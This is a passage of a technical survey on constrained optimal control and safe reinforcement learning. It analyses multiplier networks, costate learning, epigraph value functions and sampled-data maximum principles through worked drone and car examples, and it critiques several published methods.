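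The drone example shows why the penalty helps. Let the reward be −∫u dt again, let F be the drone's largest signed violation δ, and start with λ = 3 and ρ = 5. The drone maximises −(1 − δ) − 3δ − 2.5δ², which gives δ = −0.4, so it climbs to 1.4. After one update, the target for λ is 3 + 5(−0.4) = 1, which is the correct shadow price. If F can't be negative, the drone stops at height 1, so F is zero and λ stays at 3.

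This second case applies to ALaM's F, which counts unsafe steps. Since F is never below −λ/ρ, the slack is always zero and the multiplier never falls. The experiments therefore use the relaxed constraint F(x) ≤ 0.1.

With F as the time below ground, a tolerance of 0.1 and ρ = 5, the drone's multiplier goes from 0 to 0.056, 0.049 and then 0.050. The last value, half the tolerance, is the correct multiplier for a single flight. An ordinary scalar multiplier would hover around ½, and the drone would never settle on such a flight. The quadratic penalty lets it settle by making the objective curve downwards around the solution. If the tolerance were 0, λ would stay at 0 because the penalty alone would keep the drone safe.

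### The convergence proof

Zhang and colleagues prove that the multiplier function λ converges weakly to an optimal one and that every limit point of the policies is optimal. Each update leaves λ no farther from any optimal multiplier than before, and the steps shrink to zero. Weak convergence means that weighted averages of λ(x) over states converge, but the value at a particular state need not.

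The proof makes several assumptions:

- The state space is closed and bounded, and so is the set of actions, which is also convex.
- The return and F are bounded and vary continuously with the policy.
- The return is concave in the policy, and F(x) is convex in it at every state.
- The policy step finds the exact optimum, and the network matches its target exactly.
- The multipliers are square-integrable.

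The assumption that F is convex in the policy is the hardest to justify. If one drone climbs to 1 straight away and another never climbs, they spend 0 and 2 units of time below the ground, an average of 1. Averaging their climb rates gives a drone that levels off at ½ and spends 1.41 units below the ground. Convexity would require at most 1, so the assumption fails for the kind of F used in the experiments. It would hold in this comparison if F were the largest violation, which is 0 for the first drone, 1 for the second and ½ for their average.

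Occupation measures avoid this problem for a single constraint on expected cost. Zhang and colleagues say that extending them to infinitely many constraints is difficult, and they assume convexity instead.

The argument also holds only if an optimal multiplier exists. If F is the violation integrated over time, the drone's shadow price at zero tolerance is infinite, so there is no finite multiplier to converge to. A positive tolerance removes the problem in this example.

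Assuming exact approximation rules out the errors that led Zhang and colleagues to develop ALaM. Changing a network's output at one state usually changes it at nearby states too. Suppose a dangerous state exceeds the constraint limit by 1, a neighbouring safe state is 0.1 below the limit, and half of any change at one carries over to the other. With a gradient step size of 1, the safe state's multiplier should fall by 0.1, but the spillover adds 0.5, so it rises instead. Training can also erase multipliers that are still needed, because once the policy avoids a hazard, new data contain few examples of it, and training on other states may remove the multiplier that kept the policy away.

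Regression can correct the spillover by fitting both targets together, but only if they stay fixed long enough. A gradient step on the loss as Zhang and colleagues write it moves the parameters in the direction ρF·∇λ(x), averaged over states, wherever the target is above zero. Gradient ascent moves them in the same direction, with a different step size. If the program recomputes the target at every step, the two methods are nearly the same. ALaM takes five small gradient steps per multiplier update, so holding the target fixed for all five would allow some correction, though probably not an exact fit.

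### The experiments

Zhang and colleagues combined ALaM with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. They tested it on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot environments. The robots had to reach goals, press buttons, circle a track or run under a speed limit. They trained each method five times on each task, with four million steps per run.

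The comparison included SAC with a scalar multiplier, a PID multiplier and a scalar augmented Lagrangian, and the multiplier network from feasible actor-critic. It also included SAC-FPI, which updates the policy differently in safe and unsafe regions, and P3O and CRPO, which learn only from fresh data. ALaM had the best overall combination of return and cost after each task's results were rescaled to a common range. The scalar multiplier and the feasible actor-critic network oscillated strongly. The PID and scalar augmented Lagrangian methods were steadier but often had lower returns.

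An ablation kept ALaM's quadratic penalty but trained the multiplier network by gradient ascent instead of regression. This version oscillated more and did worse on return and safety. Regression therefore seems to help, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit comes from the fixed target rather than from clipping at zero or a different step size.

The tolerance of 0.1 restricts distant danger much less than immediate danger. A state that is already unsafe can't satisfy it, because F is at least 1 there. But a policy that is certain to take a single unsafe step 230 steps ahead can still satisfy it, because that step contributes only 0.099.

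### Starting states and moments

The multiplier network assigns a number to each starting state, whereas the constraint measure μ assigns weight to moments along one optimal path. They are closely related when F is the largest signed violation. From a state on the optimal path, the best continuation is the rest of that path. If the limit loosens by ε from then on, the reward rises by ε times the weight of μ that remains. So, where the multiplier is unique,

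λ(x*(t), t) = the total weight of μ from time t to the end

The constraint measure is therefore the rate at which the correct λ falls along the path. For the drone with reward −½∫u² dt, λ is 0.536 until t = 1.73 and then falls at rate 2 until it reaches zero at the summit. That rate is the density of μ. In the Bryson–Denham problem with ℓ = 1/9, λ starts at 36, falls to 18 when the mass reaches the ceiling and to 0 when it leaves. (At states exactly on the limit, larger values are also valid.)

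With reward −∫u dt, the drone's λ is 1 before the summit and 0 after it. Because this jump has a finite size, a network can approximate it well except in a short interval around t = 2. A network meant to output the density of μ can't approximate the atom this way.

Suppose a network penalizes violations per unit of time, using a multiplier for each state with a maximum of M. The drone then stops at least 1/(4M²) below the summit, no matter how the multipliers vary between states. A constant multiplier of M gives exactly that minimum shortfall.

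The dual problem has the same difficulty. A density of M spread over an interval of length 1/M around the summit gives an upper bound of −1 + 1/(12M²) on the reward. The bound approaches the true value of −1 as M grows, but no density reaches it. *Everywhere Learning* (2026), which treats constraints that apply to every data point in supervised learning, restricts multipliers to integrable functions. It defines an optimal multiplier only when the best bound is attained, so this problem has none under its definition. Requiring multipliers to be square-integrable also excludes the limit, because the integral of the squared density is M, which grows without bound.

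For ALaM's own F, λ(x) is less directly related to μ. It is the shadow price of the discounted number of unsafe steps from x, and converting it into a shadow price of the safety limit requires knowing how that number changes as the limit moves.

### Zero, finite and infinite

Ma and colleagues proposed interpreting the multiplier as a safety indicator. Zero means the state is inside the feasible region, the set of states that some policy can keep safe. A nonzero finite value means the state is on the region's boundary, and an infinite value means it is outside. Fischer and colleagues interpret the multiplier the same way for highway driving.

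The drone with reward −½∫u² dt shows where this goes wrong:

| Starting height | λ(x) | Reading | Actual situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0 | Inside | Safe without climbing |
| 0 | 0.536 | On the boundary | 2.75 above the lowest survivable height |
| −2 | 2 | On the boundary | 0.75 above it |
| −2.74 | 2.98 | On the boundary | 0.01 above it |
| −2.8 | Infinite | Outside | No safe flight |

A finite multiplier means that staying safe reduces the reward, which can happen far from the edge of the feasible region. The multiplier rises towards 3 as the starting height approaches that edge, then jumps to infinity. With reward −∫u dt, the multiplier is 1 at every survivable height below 1, so it gives even less warning of the edge.

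A multiplier can also be zero even when its constraint matters. In the ALaM example without a tolerance, the quadratic penalty enforces safety and λ stays at zero, even though removing the constraint would raise the drone's reward by 1.

No trained network outputs infinity, so treating an infinite multiplier as a sign of infeasibility requires a finite threshold. Ma and colleagues used 2, based on the average ratio between the reward and cost gradients. But at stationarity, a finite multiplier roughly equals this ratio at its own state, so it can exceed the threshold where safety requires giving up an unusually large amount of reward. For the drone, a threshold of 2 would label every height between −2.75 and −2 as infeasible. The published evidence for the indicator is two selected episodes. In one, the multiplier exceeded 2 while moving blocks obstructed the robot and fell once they had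 passed. The paper doesn't report how often the indicator is correct.

### Why multipliers fall with speed inside obstacles

Zhang and colleagues also interpret their multipliers as measures of risk. They mapped λ(x) in a navigation task at several speeds. As speed increased, the multipliers rose around the obstacles, which they attribute to longer braking distances. The multipliers fell inside the obstacles because a faster robot leaves sooner.

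The rise around obstacles is consistent with a price, since a faster robot must brake harder to stay safe. The fall inside them is harder to explain as a price, because every state inside an obstacle violates the tolerance of 0.1 and so has an infinite exact multiplier at any speed. The network's output there is finite only because training is limited.

Each update raises the target inside an obstacle by ρ(F − 0.1). A robot that needs 50 steps to get out has F = 39.5, and one that needs 10 steps has F = 9.6. The slower robot's multiplier therefore grows about four times as fast and is larger whenever training stops. This would produce the pattern in the maps even if λ(x) had no relation to a marginal price.

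A simple model shows what the price would be if the limit were loose enough for these states to meet it. If the robot has a distance L left to cross at speed v, its remaining time inside is L/v, and a small increase in speed shortens that time at the rate L/v². If each extra unit of speed lowers the reward by k, the price of saving a unit of time is kv²/L. Doubling the speed halves the time in violation but quadruples the price. In this model, multipliers that fall as speed rises move in the same direction as the time in violation and in the opposite direction to the price.

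Such a map may still help an engineer find dangerous states, but F measures time in violation more directly, and the program has already trained a critic to estimate it. Zhang and colleagues call their multipliers well calibrated because the maps look physically plausible. They don't compare the multipliers with exact shadow prices, though the drone problem is small enough to allow it.

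## Learning the costate with neural networks

While a multiplier network learns the shadow price of the safety limit, other methods train a network to output the costate p, which is the shadow price of the state. The controller chooses the control that maximises H = r + p·f. Because p is the slope of the value function, the controller doesn't need the function's level. *Optimality-Informed Neural Networks for Lunar Landing Trajectory Optimization* (2026) uses a network to represent the costates for a lander's position, velocity and mass, then computes the thrust from them with a closed-form formula. By Pontryagin's equations, the position costate is constant and the velocity costate changes linearly with time. The design builds in both facts, so the network has less to learn.

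### Accurate values with inaccurate slopes

The simplest way to get a costate is to train an ordinary critic and differentiate it, but a small ripple in the critic's values can cause a large error in its slope. For the drone with reward −∫u dt, V = −(1 − x) before the summit and below height 1, so the true price is 1. Suppose the critic has learned V + 0.01·sin(100x) instead. Its values are off by at most 0.01, or 1% of the reward for the whole flight from height 0. But its slope is 1 + cos(100x), which falls from 2 to 0 over a climb of just 0.03, so the slope error can be as large as the true price.

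This is enough to crash the drone. The drone climbs at full rate where the slope is above 1 and stops where the slope is below 1. Starting from height 0, it stops at 0.016, where the slope drops below 1. The hill reaches that height at t = 1.008.

If the value error is smooth, with size at most ε everywhere and second derivative at most M, a standard inequality bounds the slope error by √(2εM). With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the bound is 0.14. Because of the square root, halving the bound for a fixed M requires a value error four times smaller. The bound does not apply at a kink, such as the one in V at height 1, because the second derivative there is infinite.

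A critic's values can converge while its gradients don't, which Bo, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Time and State*, give as a reason to learn gradients directly. Fairbank (2008) had gone further in *Reinforcement Learning by Value-Gradients*, arguing that value gradients are the actual objective of any value-learning algorithm for control. Errors are milder when value differences are computed from learned gradients. If a learned slope is accurate to 0.01, these differences are accurate to 0.01 per unit of height.

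### Critics that output the gradient

*Dual heuristic programming* trains a critic with one output for each state variable. *The Importance of Clipping in Neurocontrol by Direct Gradient Descent* (2013) contrasts this vector critic with the scalar critic of heuristic dynamic programming, which outputs the value. The training target comes from differentiating the relation between the value now and the value one step later. If F(x, u) is the next state and π is the policy, the target is

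p_k = r_x + r_u·π_x + γp_{k+1}·(F_x + F_u·π_x)

*The Voltage Regulation of Boost Converters Using Dual Heuristic Programming* (2020) uses this recursion to control a power converter. The program needs the state, the policy, and the derivatives of the reward and of a dynamics model, so recorded rewards alone are not enough. As in continuous time, the terms in π_x cancel when the policy is optimal and its action lies strictly between the bounds, which leaves the discrete costate equation.

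*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) cites a 1992 chapter by Paul Werbos for the method. Werbos later reported in *Stable Adaptive Control Using New Critic Designs* that none of the established ways of training a critic, including this one, had the strong stability property he wanted, even for a linear system without noise. Variants based on the Galerkin method, a classical technique for solving differential equations, were stable in that case but almost always converged to the wrong weights when there was noise. Fairbank proved that one value-gradient algorithm is equivalent to a policy-gradient algorithm. The equivalence gave a convergence proof, but he admitted that it did "somewhat discredit the usefulness of using a value-function".

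Leeftink and colleagues add a loss that trains a recurrent policy's memory (its hidden state) to encode the value gradient of an ordinary critic. The policy needs this memory because its sensors don't show the whole state. To test whether the memory contained true costates, they computed 500 optimal trajectories for a model of a nerve cell and fitted a linear formula to predict the costates from the memory. The formula explained 73% to 91% of the variance in the costates when the policy was trained on reward alone, depending on the type of network, and 87% to 95% when the loss was added. The loss also raised returns on two simulated humanoid robots.

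This shows that the memory contains much of the information in the costate. But an engineer couldn't use the formula to find an unknown shadow price, because fitting it required the true costates. The method also assumes that V is differentiable, and Leeftink and colleagues leave state constraints to future work.

### Costates from whole trajectories

Eberhard, Vernade and Muehlebach (2024), in *A Pontryagin Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, do without a critic. Their program learns a fixed list of actions, one for each time step, and improves it as follows:

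1. Run the actions on the real system and record the states.
2. Estimate two matrices for each step, A_k and B_k, which describe how the next state responds to the current state and action.
3. Set the final costate to the gradient of the final reward and work backwards with p_k = r_x + A_k·p_{k+1}.
4. Change each action a little in the direction r_u + B_k·p_{k+1}.

The reward's derivatives are known, so only A_k and B_k need estimating. The first version of the method estimates them by differentiating an approximate model. The second runs the system several times with slightly perturbed actions and fits the matrices by least squares. The third needs only one run per update because it starts from the previous estimates and gives older data less and less weight.

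Eberhard and colleagues prove that the actions approach a stationary point of the true objective if the matrices are accurate enough. When the state and the action are single numbers, the allowed relative error in A_k shrinks by a factor of three with each step and is below 0.002% by the tenth. This condition is probably much stricter than necessary. In pendulum swing-up tests, the method still worked with a considerably wrong model, while planning entirely inside the model worked reliably only if the model was exact. The one-run version learned almost as fast as a version given the true matrices. On two simulated walking robots, it performed about as well as soft actor-critic over episodes of 100 steps.

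The theorem is about the actions. The costates still contain any error in A_k, so the shadow prices can be wrong even when the actions are good. A fixed list of actions also can't react to disturbances, and Eberhard and colleagues treat a problem without state constraints.

Before training is complete, this backward recursion and dual heuristic programming estimate different quantities. In the earlier problem with dx/dt = u, x(0) = 2 and reward −½∫u² dt − ½x(1)², the true starting costate is −1. Suppose the current policy is u = −x. Dual heuristic programming learns the slope of this policy's return with respect to the starting state, which is −1.135 and includes the effect of the starting state on later actions. The backward recursion holds the actions fixed and gives −0.736. The two estimates fall on either side of the true value, and they both equal it only when the policy is optimal.

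### Learning with noise and without a model

When noise acts on the system, the costate becomes random too. The *stochastic maximum principle* describes it with a backward stochastic differential equation. The equation fixes the costate at the end of the task, but its value at each earlier moment can depend only on information available by then. Solving the equation normally requires a model. Bo and colleagues avoid both the model and the costate by learning H_u, the slope of the Hamiltonian in the control, as a function of time and state.

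The method relies on an identity from the maximum principle. If the program shifts its actions by a small amount εβ(t), the expected total reward changes by about ε times the average of ∫H_u·β dt. The program can therefore measure H_u along any direction β by running the system with and without the shift. To train a network to approximate H_u, it uses the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each parameter as the directions. It then runs the system again to measure how the states respond to each policy parameter, and uses these responses and the learned H_u to improve the policy. The program needs the states, the actions and the total reward of each run, but not the reward at each moment.

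Bo and colleagues prove that the objective converges and the policy gradient goes to zero if the step sizes and estimation errors shrink suitably. They also prove that their policy gradient equals the one from advantage rates, even though the two use different costates during training. In a linear problem with a known solution, the parameters they plot converged to their true values. In an investment problem with neural networks, which the theory doesn't cover, the learned policy closely followed the optimal one.

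The algorithm's main drawback is the number of runs it needs. With the published settings, it takes about 12 million runs to solve the linear problem, which has four parameters for H_u and three for the policy. Even a small neural network has over a hundred parameters, and each needs its own batch of shifted runs at every update.

The learned function is also an awkward source of prices, because H_u is zero wherever the best control is strictly between its bounds. For the drone with reward −½∫u² dt, H_u = p − u, so a perfectly trained network outputs zero along the optimal flight whatever the price is. Recovering p = u requires separate knowledge of the penalty for climbing, which the program never observes.

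The method doesn't cover state constraints. It learns H_u as a function of time and state, which is possible only because the costate is also a function of time and state when there are no constraints. A stochastic maximum principle with constraints exists, but Bo and colleagues haven't been able to show that its costate can be written this way.

### The missing constraint term

If any of these methods ignores the limit, the drone flies into the hill just after t = 1. Its dynamics and reward don't contain x, so the backward recursion only copies the final costate, which is 0, back to the start. With a costate of 0, climbing isn't worthwhile. The correct recursion subtracts h_x·μ_k at each step, where μ_k is the weight of the constraint measure during that step. For the drone, this adds 1 at the summit. Using this recursion requires a value of μ_k for every step.

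The network must also fit the costate's jump at t = 2. If its output falls from 1 to 0 over an interval of 0.01, the squared error integrates to only 0.0008, although the largest error is still ½. The difficulty is greater for *physics-informed* networks, which learn by reducing the residual, the amount by which their output fails to satisfy a differential equation. Away from the atom, the drone's costate equation is dp/dt = 0. A fall of 1 over an interval of length w has slope −1/w, so the squared residual integrates to 1/w, which is 10 for an interval of 0.1 and 100 for an interval of 0.01. The loss therefore grows as the network fits the jump more closely, even though the useless answer p = 0 has zero loss.

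Checking the equation only at sampled times doesn't solve this, because a jump between two samples adds nothing to the loss. The network could place the jump at t = 1.5 as easily as at the summit, so training needs separate information about where the path touches its limit.

One option is to train the costate network without obstacles and enforce safety separately when the system runs. *An Adjoint-based Neural Regulator for Real-Time Optimal Control with State Constraints* (Agboola, Tong and Inyang-Udoh, 2026) does this for a wheeled robot. With two randomly placed obstacles, the robot reached its target in 82% of 100 trials, compared with 38% for soft actor-critic with a safety filter. In the example runs with obstacles, each decision took 1.4 milliseconds, while a conventional controller that solved a new optimisation problem each time took 800 milliseconds or more.

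These costates don't include the price of an obstacle, and they may not even price the robot's position in empty space. The training loss is the cost of the resulting path plus a penalty on the absolute values of the costates. The robot controls its acceleration and rate of turn, so only the costates for speed and heading affect the path. The position costates affect only the penalty, so training pushes them to zero, even though position is what an obstacle restricts. The network can therefore control the robot well while outputting the wrong price for most of its state.

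### Replacing the limit with a soft penalty

A more common approach is to replace the constraint with a penalty, so that the standard maximum principle applies without state constraints. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *A Transformer-Based Approach for Real-Time Multi-Agent Path Planning* to plan collision-free paths for up to 128 agents. The penalty is −ε·log(s) when s, the distance to a collision, is above a small threshold l. Below l it continues as a quadratic, which stays finite even after a collision. The costate no longer jumps, so the network can learn to satisfy the ordinary costate equation.

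With this penalty, the path can cross the limit, unlike with the pure logarithmic barrier that Malisani analysed. If we apply the published settings, ε = 0.00001 and l = 0.0001, to the drone with reward −∫u dt, the implied density of μ at the limit is 2ε/l = 0.2. Even if the drone touched the ground for all three units of time, the total weight of μ would be only 0.6, and a weight of 1 is needed to bring the costate from 1 to 0. The rest can come only from time spent underground, where the density is higher. The best flight therefore levels off about 0.008 below the summit and spends 0.18 units of time inside the hill.

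Zhang, Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty biases the solution and that ε and l control the trade-off between cost and safety. With this penalty, the costate correctly prices a displacement in the softened problem, but the price of the limit at any one moment depends on the chosen settings, as it does with Malisani's barrier. A smaller l makes the drone safer but the costate steeper, which brings back the difficulty of fitting a jump.

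### The epigraph method

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, keep the hard constraint and change the value function instead. The usual one is discontinuous where safety fails, and networks fit discontinuities badly. The method minimises a running cost l, and it adds a variable z, which is an allowance for future cost:

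V(x, z) = min over controls of max{worst future h, future cost − z}

If V ≤ 0, some control is safe and costs no more than z. The smallest such z is the cost of the best safe path. The pairs (x, z) with z at or above this cost form its *epigraph*, which gives the method its name. The allowance z changes at the rate dz/dt = −l − ln γ·z, so it falls as the system incurs cost, with a correction for discounting.

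For the drone, the cost is the total climb. From height x, stopping δ below the summit gives a violation of δ and a cost of 1 − δ − x. The best compromise makes the violation equal to the amount by which the cost exceeds z, so without discounting V = (1 − x − z)/2. At x = 0, V is zero when z = 1, the cost of the best safe flight. A drone that starts at −2.8 can't avoid going 0.05 underground, so its V is at least 0.05 for every z. V is still finite, so a network can learn it, whereas the ordinary cost is infinite.

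The shadow price can still be computed from the exact V. The cost of the best safe path changes with height at the rate −V_x/V_z. For the drone, V_x and V_z are both −½, so the rate is −1, which means an extra unit of height saves one unit of climbing.

Wang and colleagues derive the following equation for V:

max{h(x) − V, min over u of [V_x·f − V_z·l + ln γ·V]} = 0

Either the worst violation is happening now, so V = h, or V stays consistent with its later values along the best path. The derivation is flawed when γ is below 1, because it discounts both the future violation and the cost, while the definition of V discounts only the cost. For example, a stationary system at h = −1, with no cost and a large allowance, has V = −1 by definition, but with γ = 0.99 the left side of the equation is 0.01 instead of 0.

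**Training.** The program learns one critic for the future cost and another for the worst future violation, and combines them as the larger of violation and cost − z. Earlier epigraph methods chose z at random during training and searched for the right value at every step when the system ran. Wang and colleagues compute the best value, z*, during training, so the final policy doesn't need z. If the violation critic predicts a safe future, z* equals the predicted cost. If it predicts a violation, no z is large enough and the program uses a preset maximum. The critics then learn from three losses:

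- The *residual loss* is the squared amount by which the combined critic fails the equation above.
- The *target loss* compares the combined critic with the worst violation and total cost of an actual run. The task has no fixed end and so no final condition, which means that the equation alone could lead training to a wrong solution.
- The *value-gradient loss* compares the critic's slope with a backward recursion. Each step adds l_x·Δt if the cost term is at least as large as the violation term, and h_x·Δt otherwise.

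Two more networks learn the dynamics and the running cost, and supply the derivatives for the recursion. The policy learns to lower the value of the bracketed expression in the equation for V.

**Benchmarks.** The tests used six tasks in which simulated agents move around obstacles or each other, along with running robots that must avoid walls and whose joints are controlled by several agents. The agents made decisions at irregular intervals. The baselines included two Lagrangian methods, a trust-region method, a method based on barrier functions and an earlier epigraph method, all with the residual loss added to their critics. Wang and colleagues' method had the lowest or nearly the lowest cost and violation rate on every task. The violation rate is the share of test episodes with any violation, so a low rate is evidence of safety in simulation but does not guarantee it.

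Wang and colleagues also tested a problem with a reference solution, in which two masses are on springs and the first may not move more than 0.02 past the second. Their critic closely followed the reference values and actions. When they replaced the epigraph form with a collision penalty, the actions became unstable, and the critic's values were so far off that the team had to divide them by 20 to fit them on the same graph.

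The reference solution takes the best control without the limit and corrects it at each moment to satisfy a safety condition on dh/dt. The result isn't generally the best constrained control, because the correction doesn't account for the limit in advance. The controls are forces on the masses, so the limit has order two and dh/dt doesn't contain the control. As printed, the correction formula therefore divides by zero whenever a correction is needed. Where the formula is defined, it returns the unconstrained control, so the limit has no effect. The comparison also covers values and actions but not gradients, so it doesn't test any shadow price.

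**Ablations.** Removing the target loss or the value-gradient loss made the results much worse, while removing the residual loss had only a minor effect. Accurate gradients seem to matter more here than a close fit to the equation. Multiplying the weight of any one loss by 20 also made the results worse. In another test, setting z below z* lowered the cost slightly but greatly increased violations, while setting it above z* reduced violations but raised the cost.

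**Disturbances and time steps.** Noise with a variance of 0.1 in the states made little difference, but variances of 0.5 and 1 degraded the critics and eventually caused policies to fail. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any model of uncertainty. On three tasks, the agents' average distance from their targets grew as the time step got longer. Longer steps give the policy fewer chances to correct errors and make the learned gradients less accurate.

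### What the switch does to the price

At the best compromise, the violation and the overspend are equal, and the slope of the exact V is a weighted average of their slopes. For the drone, each slope has a weight of ½, so the ratio of the constraint's weight to the cost's weight is 1, which is the shadow price of raising the ground everywhere. In the recursion that Wang and colleagues use, a switch gives all the weight to one slope, so the ratio can only be zero or infinite. The infinite case corresponds to an abnormal multiplier with ψ = 0.

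Their training record shows the switch moving from one extreme to the other. After 1,000 episodes on one navigation task, the agents often violated the limit, z* was at its maximum, and the constraint had all the weight. After 12,000 episodes, the switch alternated. After 23,000, the whole path was safe and the cost had all the weight. By then the recursion gave the obstacles a shadow price of zero, even though the agents had to steer around them. On the drone's best safe flight, the recursion gives a slope of 0, but the correct slope is −1.

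The recursion also gives the wrong costate when all the weight is on the constraint. It adds h_x at every step, but h_x should enter only once, at the moment of the worst violation. Suppose the drone levels off 0.01 below the summit. A violation lies ahead or is under way until t = 2.1, so the recursion adds −1 per unit of time until then, for a total of −2.1, ignoring discounting. The correct value is −1, the rate at which the violation at the summit changes with height.

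The policy can still learn to be safe, because the switch alternates during training and the policy receives both kinds of gradient. Their average proportions might approach the correct price, but the method doesn't record them and the final critics don't contain them. To get the price, an engineer would need to train a critic that depends on z, as the earlier epigraph methods did, and compute −V_x/V_z from it, which again means differentiating a network trained mainly on values.

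## What sampling in time does to the prices

Up to now the drone could change its climb rate at any instant, and the height limit applied at every instant. A digital controller chooses a climb rate and holds it until the next sample. It may also check the drone's height only at the samples. A learning program adds up rewards and costs step by step, regardless of how long each step is. These three changes affect the prices differently, so we take them one at a time.

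### Holding the control

Suppose the control has the constant value u_i from one sample time t_i to the next. Bourdin and Trélat (2015), in *Optimal sampled-data control, and generalizations on time scales*, proved a maximum principle for this case. The costate equation and the terminal conditions are the same as before. Only the maximisation condition changes. If the allowed controls form a convex set, it becomes

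(v − u_i)·∫H_u(x(t), u_i, p(t), t) dt ≤ 0 for every allowed v

where the integral runs from t_i to t_{i+1}. When the controller holds its control, a small change δu is constant over the interval and comes out of the integral ∫H_u·δu dt that gives its effect on the reward, so only the average of H_u matters. If u_i lies strictly between its bounds, that average is zero.

The averaged condition is weaker than Pontryagin's. The classical proof switches the control to another value for an arbitrarily short time, which is impossible when the control is held constant between samples. For example, if dx/dt = u³ with u between −1 and 1, no running reward and p = 1, the Hamiltonian is u³. Its slope at u = 0 is zero, so u = 0 satisfies the averaged condition even though u = 1 gives a larger Hamiltonian. The difference disappears when H is concave in u. Bourdin and Trélat (2015) point out in *Pontryagin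 maximum principle for optimal sampled-data control problems* that u_i then maximises the average Hamiltonian over its interval.

In one worked example, a car starts at rest at a distance of 2 from the origin and must be at rest at the origin at t = 4. Its acceleration u must stay between −1 and 1, and the reward is −∫u² dt. In continuous time, the best acceleration is half the velocity costate and rises linearly from −0.75 to 0.75. When the control is held constant over each interval, each u_i is half the average of the velocity costate over its interval. For one-second steps, this gives −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6.

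The position costate, the shadow price of starting farther away, is −0.75 in continuous time. Solving the averaged conditions gives −0.8 for steps of one second, −0.762 for half a second and −0.7505 for a tenth of a second. The magnitude is slightly larger with sampling because the car has less freedom in how it covers the distance, and the excess over 0.75 shrinks with the square of the step length.

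Bourdin and Trélat (2023), in *Convergence in nonlinear optimal sampled-data control problems*, prove that such convergence is general. As the longest interval shrinks to zero, the optimal paths and their costates converge uniformly to those of the continuous problem. The main hypotheses are:

- The allowed controls form a closed, bounded and convex set, and all admissible paths stay within a common bound.
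- At each state and time, the available combinations of velocity, running cost and their derivatives form a convex set, in a suitable sense. This holds, for example, when the control enters the dynamics linearly and the cost quadratically.
- The continuous problem has a single optimal path with a single set of multipliers, and the multiplier ψ on the reward is positive.

Ruling out abnormal multipliers matters even before costates are considered. If they exist, controls held constant over each time step may fail to reach a required end point, however short the steps are. The costates can also converge without the controls converging, unless the costate determines the control, as it does for the parked car but not for the drone with reward −∫u dt.

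The theorem covers bounds on the control and conditions on the start and end of the path. Bourdin and Trélat leave open the case of limits that apply along the path, such as the drone's.

### Paths that bounce on the limit

Bourdin and Dhar (2020), in *Optimal sampled-data controls with running inequality state constraints*, proved the maximum principle for held controls with such limits. It combines the averaged condition with the constraint measure μ, so the costate can jump. (Bettiol and Bourdin (2021), in *Pontryagin maximum principle for state constrained optimal sampled-data control problems*, extended it to more general sets of sampling times.)

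When Bourdin and Dhar solved some simple problems numerically, they noticed that the paths never followed the limit. They bounced on it, touching only at sample times. To see why, suppose a path touches the limit at a time t between two samples. The control is constant around t, so h varies smoothly there, and its first nonzero time derivative at t decides what happens next:

- If that derivative has odd order, h changes sign at t, and the path is unsafe on one side.
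- If it has even order and is positive, h is positive on both sides, and the path is unsafe before and after.
- If it has even order and is negative, the path touches the limit and stays safe.

Bourdin and Dhar's theorem assumes that some derivative is always nonzero and that the safe case never occurs. Every contact must then fall on a sample time, so the measure consists of one nonnegative number per sample and is much easier to compute. Their program starts with guesses for these numbers and the final state, integrates backwards, and adjusts the guesses until the path has the correct initial state and complementary slackness holds.

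One of their examples resembles a flight through a valley. The craft's height x starts at 6 and follows dx/dt = u, with u ≥ −3. The reward is −∫(x + u²/4) dt on [0, 4], and the ground is at height h(t) = ½(t − 2)² + 2. Since d²h/dt² = 1, the theorem applies. In continuous time, the craft meets the ground at about t = 2.16 and follows it to the end. The ground constraint's measure has density ½ while the craft follows the ground and an atom of weight 1 at t = 4.

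With 40 steps of 0.1, the craft flies in straight lines from one ground contact to the next. From Bourdin and Dhar's formula for the control, we can calculate a weight of exactly 0.05 at every contact except the first and the last, and 1.025 at the last. Dividing 0.05 by the step gives the correct density of ½. Dividing the final weight by the step gives 10.25, which is not a price in the continuous problem because that weight belongs to an atom.

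Halving the time step distinguishes a multiplier that represents a density, which also halves, from one that represents an atom, which stays about the same.

Because the drone flies over a hill, d²h/dt² = −2 and the theorem doesn't apply. Suppose the step is 0.3 and the drone climbs at a rate of 1.2 from t = 1.2 to t = 1.5, then at 0.8 until t = 1.8, and then flies level at height 1. It touches the ground at t = 1.4, 1.6 and 2, all between samples, and its reward is still −1.

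The prices are also unchanged, with p = 1 before the summit and 0 after it. But the averaged condition now covers the whole interval from 1.8 to 2.1. The average of H_u = p − 1 over that interval is −1/3, so the drone must not climb during it and has to reach its final height by t = 1.8. In continuous time it could keep climbing until t = 2.

### Checking the limit only at samples

If the program checks the ground only every 0.3 units of time, the highest ground it finds is 0.99, at t = 2.1, so the drone has to climb only 0.99. The multiplier is 1 at t = 2.1 and zero at every other sample. Raising the ground at t = 2.1 by a small ε raises the required climb by ε, so 1 is the correct price there for the sampled problem.

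| Step | Cost of the best flight | Time of the multiplier | Multiplier | Multiplier divided by step | Worst violation between samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.99 | 2.1 | 1 | 3.3 | 0.0225 |
| 0.03 | 0.9999 | 2.01 | 1 | 33 | 0.000225 |
| 0.003 | 0.999999 | 2.001 | 1 | 333 | 0.00000225 |

As the step shrinks, the weight stays at 1 and moves towards the summit, while the density grows without bound. The logarithmic barrier produced a similar pattern, with ε in place of the step. A multiplier network that prices violations per unit of time and has a maximum output of 10 could represent the price at a step of 0.3 but not at 0.03.

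The sampled costate is 1 until t = 2.1, whereas the true one falls to 0 at t = 2. Between those times the error is 1, the largest possible here. A shorter step makes the error briefer but no smaller. Uniform convergence, as in Bourdin and Trélat's theorem, is therefore impossible for this problem, but the weight and position of the atom do converge.

The last column of the table is for a drone that just meets the sampled limits on the hillside. It flies in a straight line between two points on the ground, and because the hill curves downwards, the line passes below the surface. In general, if the system is safe at two neighbouring samples and d²h/dt² is at least −K between them, the violation in between is at most KΔ²/8, where Δ is the step. For the drone K = 2, so the bound is Δ²/4, and the drone reaches it halfway between the samples. A drone that climbs early and waits at 0.99 goes only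 0.01 below the summit. Both flights have the same reward and the same multiplier, so the multiplier doesn't show how deep the violation is.

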